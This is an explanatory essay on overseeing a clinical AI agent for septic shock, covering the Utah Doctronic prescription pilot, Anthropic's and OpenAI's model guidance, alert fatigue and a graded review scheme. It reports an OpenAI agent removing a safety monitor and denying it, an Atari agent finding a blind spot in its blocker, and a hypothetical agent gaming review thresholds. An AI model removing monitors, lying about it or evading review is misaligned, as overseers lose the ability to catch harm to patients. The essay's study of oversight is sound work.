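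These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) describes an amendment that postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A sepsis agent would most likely fall in the second group. Until the duties apply, its maker would still have to comply with European medical device law.

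### Utah's prescription pilot

In Utah, the company Doctronic has been testing an AI system that renews prescriptions, with a plan to reduce human review in stages. State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, commits the state's licensing division not to enforce certain rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. Patients who are harmed can still sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

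In a Utah pilot program, Doctronic's AI system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports 191 permitted drugs, including psychiatric drugs and birth control but no injections. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system then looks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is still working.

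These limits resemble a support boundary, but a much tighter one than BCQ or SPIBB would set, because a clinician must already have chosen the treatment for that patient. Almost the only unusual thing the system can do is grant or refuse a renewal when a doctor would have done the opposite.

Doctronic's AI has to hand a case to a physician if the request falls outside established guidelines, is clinically complex or involves conflicting information, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Medical Economics (2026) also lists worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions as reasons for a handoff. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician themselves.

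In phase one of the three-phase pilot, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The department says that in phase two clinicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in phase three they check random samples. Fierce Healthcare instead reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a sample of about 10%.

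The difference could matter a lot, because if 10 of 1,000 renewals are wrong, a 10% sample will include one of them on average and has about a 35% chance of including none.

Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months, all in phase one. For every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two physicians supported 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about two per 100 requests that neither supported. The system declined the other 28 requests and referred them to physicians, who thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them.

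These figures are encouraging for a simple task, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The 97% agreement rate is also somewhat inflated, because a second physician looked only at cases where the first had doubts, which could raise the rate but never lower it. The rate measures how closely the system follows physicians' practice, not whether patients stay well. Utah's AI office has begun an independent review.

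Doctronic's application cites an earlier company study that shows how an agreement rate can count against an AI even when it performs better than the clinician. Across 500 urgent-care consultations, Doctronic's AI and the clinician made the same leading diagnosis 81% of the time. Where the two differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36% of cases.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the pilot only after it began. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one but not for the later phases, in which patients may receive drugs before a physician has reviewed the case. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

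Another concern is that the system may lack information about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's existing health record, and compares the advantages of access with how much information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. If clinicians often have little more than the AI does, a missing record is a weaker objection to the pilot, though it may be a good reason to improve ordinary renewals as well.

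### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

General-purpose agents can do far more than renew prescriptions, and no list could cover every action open to them, so their developers write broader guidance. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses to train them.

Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach new and controversial conclusions in its thinking, but to keep "a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways". If Claude's reasoning leads to a conclusion that nearly everyone would consider seriously wrong, Claude should suspect the reasoning, however convincing it seems.

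"Conventional" here mostly describes how an agent behaves, not how many doctors choose a drug. An agent that openly told a doctor why an early vasopressor might be better would be behaving quite conventionally, since colleagues give one another such advice all the time. Changing the order without telling anyone would be unconventional, even if the new order was for the most common treatment.

The constitution also asks Claude to consider what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, and then to adjust for how Claude differs from a person. Such a professional works carefully even when nobody will check, stays within their authority, and speaks up about an apparent mistake while respecting the decision of whoever is in charge.

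When a departure seems justified, Anthropic wants Claude to prefer mild steps, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic action on its own. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but should not use deception or sabotage, or resist correction. It should also try to raise concerns before it starts a task, just as a surgeon with doubts should decline to operate rather than stop halfway through.

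Anthropic's reasons are mostly about Claude's situation. Claude often has limited context and may be unable to verify what it reads, take time to reflect or consult a colleague. A doctor new to a ward also lacks context, but can go to the bedside and ask a nurse. Someone may also be deceiving Claude to provoke a harmful intervention. Because many copies of Claude run at once, its mistakes can repeat across conversations. Anthropic expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows.

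Asking for confirmation delays work when people are slow to reply. On long tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude keep working where it can and make its choices clear and easy to reverse, but that the best time to wait for confirmation is just before a destructive action. This is sensible advice for software, where engineers can often undo a change, but in septic shock the harm from waiting may be as irreversible as the harm from acting.

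### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's GPT models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the version of October 29, 2026. The spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which means understanding what people want and helping them pursue it. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The model should also follow relevant social and professional norms.

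OpenAI wants its models to look beyond the literal instruction but not to replace the person's judgement with their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user might regret an angry email, for example, GPT can point this out and help the user think again. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as a choice they have already made.

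Several provisions concern acting within bounds. GPT should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent. It should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and report any disagreement openly. Even if a task looks like a simulation, it should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. For example, a sepsis agent that found the label "test environment" in a hospital's ordering system should not take it as permission to experiment with doses.

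One change, however, loosens the rules. Users can now override the principle that the model should control and communicate its side effects, which the previous version did not allow. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, regrets the change.

The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the Spec was updated, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic's constitution likewise describes what the company wants from its models, and training on it does not guarantee that they will comply.

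### When the agent thinks it knows better

Suppose a hospital builds its sepsis agent on one of these models and lets it enter orders. The doctor asks for another litre of fluid, but the agent would choose a vasopressor instead. Under either company's guidance, the agent should tell the doctor this and explain why, then order the fluid if the doctor still wants it. It should not quietly order the vasopressor or delay the fluid.

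The two documents differ more when the agent thinks an instruction is seriously wrong. Claude has some room to refuse on its own ethical judgement, while OpenAI's models have less. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The earlier version, the *Model Spec* (2025), told the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Mowshowitz finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged since then. He sees the Model Spec as mainly rules for action and the constitution as mainly about character.

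Until someone has measured how often an agent is right when it disagrees with doctors, deferring to the doctors is the more defensible choice, at least where they have time to consider the agent's reasons. If they disagreed about 100 patients and the agent was right about 60 of them, always following the doctors would mean 20 more wrong decisions than always following the agent. But few hospitals could know that the figure was 60, because disagreements are most common over treatments that doctors rarely give, and the records are least reliable for those treatments.

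### Which rules look at the departure itself

| Rule | What it mainly examines | What happens if the agent recommends a rare treatment |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Changes to the product | Nothing, if the version passed its tests |
| FDA decision support guidance | Whether a professional can check the advice | Little, unless the software offers only that treatment |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The product's design and the people overseeing it | Staff must be able to reject it |
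| Utah agreement | Each renewal, and agreement with physicians | The system may not make it |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model's conduct | The model may argue for it but not impose it |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model's conduct | The same |

Whether research review is required depends mainly on an activity's purpose, so it might not catch the departure either. An agent could therefore recommend to thousands of patients a treatment that hardly any doctor would choose and still comply with the FDA's rules and the AI Act, without anyone having to examine that choice specifically.

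Utah's agreement directly addresses departures from usual practice. It rules out new treatments, sends unusual cases to a physician, and requires Doctronic to report every month how often physicians agree with the system. These terms work for prescription renewals, where there is little to gain from doing anything new. But they would prevent a sepsis agent from ever recommending an early vasopressor, however good the evidence became.

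## What oversight should a deviation trigger?

When the sepsis agent recommends a treatment that doctors rarely choose, a hospital could do anything from recording the recommendation to forbidding the treatment. Stronger responses stop more bad treatments, but they take more staff time and hold up more good ones.

### Seven possible responses

| Response | What it can catch | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
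| Record it | Patterns across many patients, after the fact | Nothing |
| Notify someone | Mistakes that person notices and acts on | Other work, briefly |
| Require reasons | Slips, and advice that nobody can justify | The order, by a minute or so |
| Get a second opinion | Mistakes the first doctor missed | The order, by minutes or hours |
| Wait for approval | The same mistakes, even if the first doctor disagrees | Treatment, until the reviewer replies |
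| Allow it only in a trial | Treatments that seem sensible but do not work | Use outside the trial, often for years |
| Forbid it | All harm from that treatment | Any benefit, indefinitely |

A hospital should record every decision the agent makes, because recording takes few resources and the ordinary decisions give the hospital something to compare the unusual ones with. But a record doesn't help the patient the agent is treating now.

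An eye and ear hospital in Shanghai already uses several of these responses. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 123,914 prescriptions that broke the rules in the hospital's software in 2024. The software stopped 1% of the prescriptions for which it only sent a reminder, 54% of those for which doctors had to either change the prescription or give a reason, and 97% of those they had to change. The hospital used different responses for different problems, so the type of response may explain only part of the gap. The study also didn't measure whether patients benefited.

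Requiring a reason probably works mainly by making doctors think again. The hospital stopped only 3% of prescriptions once the doctor had written a reason. Pharmacists could also object, but they reviewed only about 1% of the flagged prescriptions. The software issued the prescription if they didn't respond within 30 seconds, and they ran out of time in 21% of the cases sent to them. Doctors rejected 60 of their 220 objections.

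A randomised trial in Philadelphia shows that a stronger response can stop more risky orders but also delay treatment that patients need. Warfarin, a blood thinner, can cause dangerous bleeding in patients who also take a certain antibiotic. Some clinicians got an alert that almost completely blocked them from ordering the two together. Penn Medicine reports that they dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, although none came to harm. Across the 194 blocking alerts, clinicians dropped about 85 more orders than they would have at the control group's rate. The trade-off between stopping risky orders and delaying treatment could be much worse in septic shock, where patients have less time. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical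 Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* describes interviews in which hospital clinicians complained that alerts they had to answer were unhelpful and slowed their work.

### What should set off a response?

Statistical rarity is the easiest trigger to automate. A computer can compare each recommendation with the records, and nobody has to decide in advance which treatments are bad. But an unusual treatment is not necessarily a bad one, as the example of peripheral lines showed, and a rarity flag would miss a harmful treatment that is in common use.

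A hospital could instead base oversight on how severe the possible harm is and whether staff could reverse it. In intensive care, though, almost every decision could contribute to a death, so severity alone would flag nearly all of them. Reversibility is more useful, and the usual treatment is not always the easier one to reverse. The effect of norepinephrine fades within minutes of stopping the drug, while a litre of fluid is hard to remove.

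If oversight depended on the strength of the evidence for a deviation, a well-tested one would not trigger it. An example is giving a vasopressor early, which the ARISE FLUIDS trial tested. But someone would have to judge the evidence and keep that judgement current. A strict standard would also flag much of ordinary care, including the guideline's own advice on fluid.

Disagreement among models can reveal unfamiliar cases, as it does for the imitator that asks for help when its models of the doctors differ. It works badly when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each misjudge 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases. If they learned the same mistakes from the same records, all three could be wrong in the full 20% without disagreeing.

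Requiring a review once an agent has repeated a treatment across a set number of patients can catch a bad rule even when each decision looks reasonable. But it doesn't protect the first patients, and it interrupts good treatments too. The number chosen is also somewhat arbitrary, as it is when hospitals cap how many patients can receive an innovative treatment.

Combining triggers helps only if the hospital chooses carefully how to combine them. Suppose each of the five triggers catches 80% of harmful recommendations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, all independently. If any one trigger is enough for a flag, the hospital will catch almost all the harmful recommendations but also flag 41% of the harmless ones. If a flag needs all five, the hospital will flag almost no harmless recommendations but miss about two-thirds of the harmful ones. It makes more sense to select cases for review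 with triggers that are easy to check, then use evidence and reversibility to decide what happens next.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

In the sepsis benchmark that Alif and colleagues studied, flagging every course that included a rarely recorded treatment would select 476 of every 1,000 courses under ordinary doctors.

Suppose 10 of those 1,000 courses contain a seriously harmful decision, and nine of the 10 involve a rare treatment. The other 467 flags are false alarms, so reviewers open about 53 cases for each harmful one they find. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 476 flags takes about 79 hours.

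If they have only 20 hours, they can spend about two and a half minutes on each case. A stricter definition of "rare" would give them more time per case but leave some harmful decisions unflagged. The table assumes that every five minutes of review halves the chance of missing the harm, so a five-minute review finds half of the harmful decisions and a ten-minute review three-quarters. Every input except the 476 is invented.

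| Courses flagged per 1,000 | Harmful courses among them | Found with 20 hours | Found with 80 hours | Found with 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 476 | 9 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 8 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 7 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With 20 hours, reviewers find twice as many harmful decisions by looking at 100 courses as by looking at 476. They find more with the broadest flag only when they have about eight times as long. The narrowest flag leaves them an hour per case, far more than they need, but misses seven harmful courses.

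The broad flag looks even worse if treatment has to wait for the review. If waiting seriously harms one patient in 100, delaying treatment for 476 patients would harm about five of them, while reviewers with 20 hours would find fewer than three harmful decisions. Delaying treatment for only 100 patients would harm about one, and the reviewers would find almost six harmful decisions.

Some agents would trigger the same flag far less often than doctors would. Among the policies that Alif and colleagues tested, one trained with CQL gave a rare treatment in 3.6% of courses, and one trained with IQL, another method for learning from fixed records, did so in 1.5%. The CQL policy would produce 36 flags per 1,000 courses, so reviewers could spend about half an hour on each within their 20 hours. A hospital could therefore have time to review an agent's rare choices even if it could never review its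 doctors'.

An agent that deviates in the same way each time can also take less work to oversee. If it recommends early vasopressors for 400 patients a year, reviewing each case for ten minutes would take 67 hours. A panel could instead spend ten hours deciding whether the agent's rule is sound, then check only a sample of cases.

### How well do human reviewers perform?

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports that clinicians overrode 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings across the studies it pooled. Many overrides are correct, because many warnings do not matter for the patient concerned. Researchers judged 3.2% of overrides inappropriate in one study and over 90% in another, so there is no useful general figure. The reasons doctors gave for overriding, such as "Will monitor",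 explained little.

False alarms can also make people miss real ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 study, warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, leading clinicians to overlook those that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant than those who got fewer than 10. That study relied on self-reports, and the nurses with more alerts may have been less vigilant because their shifts were busier.

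Alerts still seem to do some good. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Only eight of the 13 randomised trials found a benefit. Most of the studies fell short on quality. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement.

Reviewers of an AI agent may trust it too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.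 Real systems may be wrong much less often, but that might make doctors even less watchful.

Explanations do not reliably fix this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people an AI system's reasons sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice, and that people defer to the system more when its output is harder to check. Rare treatments are especially hard to check, so a second opinion may be weakest in the cases where a hospital most wants one. Having the second doctor choose a treatment before seeing the agent's choice would probably help.

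### Watching an agent while it learns

Human review can also become impractical during training. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch a reinforcement learning agent play Atari video games and block any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life. After about four hours, a program trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking. It prevented every catastrophe in two simple games and made them about 50 times rarer in a third, Road Runner.

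The failures in Road Runner happened partly because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level. An early version of the blocking program stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where the program did not detect the danger.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

time = seconds per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

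In the game Pong, this came to 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours, because the agent was still making frequent mistakes. An agent that attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 decisions would need 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days of watching, because a person would have to wait much longer for each mistake that the blocking program learns from.

More recent work shows that human intervention can be practical for narrow tasks, such as the knot-hanging that Zhao, Jin and colleagues taught robots. For broader tasks, developers now typically have one AI agent monitor another's actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight.

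### When doctors overrule a guideline

Giving a doctor the final decision is only worthwhile if the doctor's judgement improves it. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) tested this for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Guidelines recommend using a simple score, CHADS2, to help decide whether to prescribe it. The score adds up risk factors such as age, diabetes and an earlier stroke.

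The study covered about 5,800 doctors and 113,000 patients in the American health system for military veterans. Before doctors first mentioned the score in their notes, they treated about half of all patients, almost regardless of risk. Afterwards, treatment of low-risk patients fell by 4.9 percentage points and treatment of high-risk patients rose by 1.6 points. But doctors who knew of the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

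Abaluck and colleagues checked whether those departures made sense by using eight randomised trials to estimate how much different patients benefit from warfarin. Most of the departures did not match these differences in benefit. If doctors had treated the same number of patients but chosen those with the highest scores, they would have prevented 18% more strokes for each bleed they caused. A guideline that used all the trials' evidence on who benefits would have raised this to 24%. Making every doctor aware of the score would have gained only 1%.

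These estimates assume that the trial results apply to veterans and that doctors were not acting on useful information missing from the trial data. Abaluck and colleagues checked some likely factors, including fall risk and whether patients take their medicine, and these explained very little. That makes it less likely that the doctors had such information, though something visible only in the consulting room could still have mattered.

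A rarity flag would have missed this problem because doctors gave warfarin to about half of their patients and withheld it from the rest. Neither choice was rare, so an agent that always followed the score would not have looked unusual either. The results also suggest that letting doctors freely overrule an agent can lose much of its benefit when good trials support its advice. There is a stronger case for giving sepsis doctors the final decision, because the evidence behind their guidelines is much weaker.

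### A graded scheme for septic shock

A hospital could combine the triggers in four steps. The thresholds are only illustrations.

1. Record every recommendation and check it against a list of known hazards, such as a large dose of fluid for a patient who already has too much. If it matches one, a doctor has to confirm it, however common the treatment is.
2. If doctors choose the treatment at least 5% of the time in similar patients, do nothing more except audit a sample.
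3. If the treatment is rarer, ask whether staff could reverse the likely harms in time and whether a good trial supports it. If both answers are yes, notify the doctor and give reasons. If only one is yes, get a second opinion first. If neither is, allow it only in a trial.
4. Count the patients across all hospitals that use the agent. After 20 patients have received the same rare treatment outside a trial, pause it until a panel has reviewed the agent's rule.

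Here is how it would treat three recommendations for patients whose blood pressure is still low after a litre of fluid.

| | More fluid | Early vasopressor, no more fluid | Untried drug for 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often doctors choose it | 90% | 1% | Never |
| Can staff reverse the harm? | Only partly | Mostly | Unknown |
| Is there a good trial? | Yes | Yes | No |
| First response | Record it | Notify the doctor, with reasons | Allow it only in a trial |
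| As numbers grow | Audit a sample | Panel review after 20 patients | Review the trial's results before wider use |
| If nobody replies | The order goes ahead | The usual treatment continues | Nobody gets the drug |

Giving more fluid triggers an interruption only if the patient's data match a known hazard. The doctor still has to examine the patient for anything the data leave out.

For the early vasopressor, the doctor would see the agent's reasons beside the usual option and decide at once. A nurse would have to watch the line for leaks, but staff can stop the drug quickly if the patient does badly. After 20 patients, the panel would consider whether the agent was choosing suitable patients and could lift the pause if it was.

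The pause matters because an agent can treat many patients before a panel meets. If hospitals use it for 10,000 patients a year and it starts giving every patient the same rare treatment, about 190 will receive it in the first week.

The untried drug needs a trial, and therefore research review, before any of the 2,000 patients gets it. If everything else has failed for a single dying patient, a doctor could instead seek a second opinion and follow the conditions in the Declaration of Helsinki. If the agent then suggested the drug for more patients, the panel should also ask why nobody was studying it, as in Earl's dual-deviation review.

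Who should review a deviation depends on what is in doubt. In their proposal for new operations, Gupta and colleagues would send doubts about safety and effectiveness to others in the surgeon's department, who know the medicine. Doubts about consent, vulnerable patients or conflicts of interest would go to an ethics committee, which might include lawyers and ethicists. They also allow for emergencies, when a surgeon may have to decide alone. Intensive-care doctors could therefore review the early vasopressor. An ethics committee would also have to review the untried drug, because many of the patients could not consent and the drug's maker would profit from good results.

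Nobody has tested this scheme. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that graded alerts and required reasons have each proved feasible, but only in single-hospital studies.

### The case for tighter limits

People who want tighter limits can object that most of this scheme depends on someone noticing a mistake. Doctors override most alerts, and even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI suggestion was wrong. Strictly limiting the agent to well-recorded treatments doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake. Twenty patients may also be far too many to treat before the panel meets. If a rare treatment kills an extra 10% of those who get it, two of the twenty will die from it on average, and nobody might connect the deaths with the treatment.

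An agent could also learn to avoid review. If its reward depends on orders going through, it may favour treatments just above the 5% threshold, or reach an unusual total dose through a series of ordinary doses. The Atari agent did something similar when it found the corner that the blocking program could not recognise. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the flags out of the agent's reward and by measuring its departures over a whole stay.

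These objections are strongest for treatments with little evidence, and the scheme is already strict about those. They are weaker for the early vasopressor, which a firm boundary could also rule out despite the support from the ARISE FLUIDS trial.

### The case for looser limits

Those who want looser limits can object that the scheme examines rare treatments closely and mostly leaves common ones alone, although common ones may do more harm in total. For example, a common treatment that causes an avoidable death in 1% of 900 patients kills nine people, while a rare treatment that causes one in 10% of ten patients kills one. The warfarin study suggests that ordinary decisions can be poor for years without anyone raising concerns.

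Reviewers may also reject a good treatment because it is unfamiliar. For example, they might once have rejected giving vasopressors through a peripheral line. Each rejection would have looked cautious, and no count of the agent's mistakes would have included the patients harmed by the resulting delay.

Doctors face far less scrutiny than this, even though they often give rare treatments too. The difference is partly fair because an agent can reach so many patients. But that reach is a reason to review the agent's rules more than its individual decisions, and to audit common treatments properly, whether a doctor or an agent chose them.

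Hospitals can adjust the scheme as results come in. If reviewers check 200 early vasopressor cases and find no serious harm caused by the drug, the true rate of such harm is probably below about 1.5%. That may be low enough to stop notifying doctors if the harm is a brief rise in blood pressure, but it would be much too high if the harm were death.
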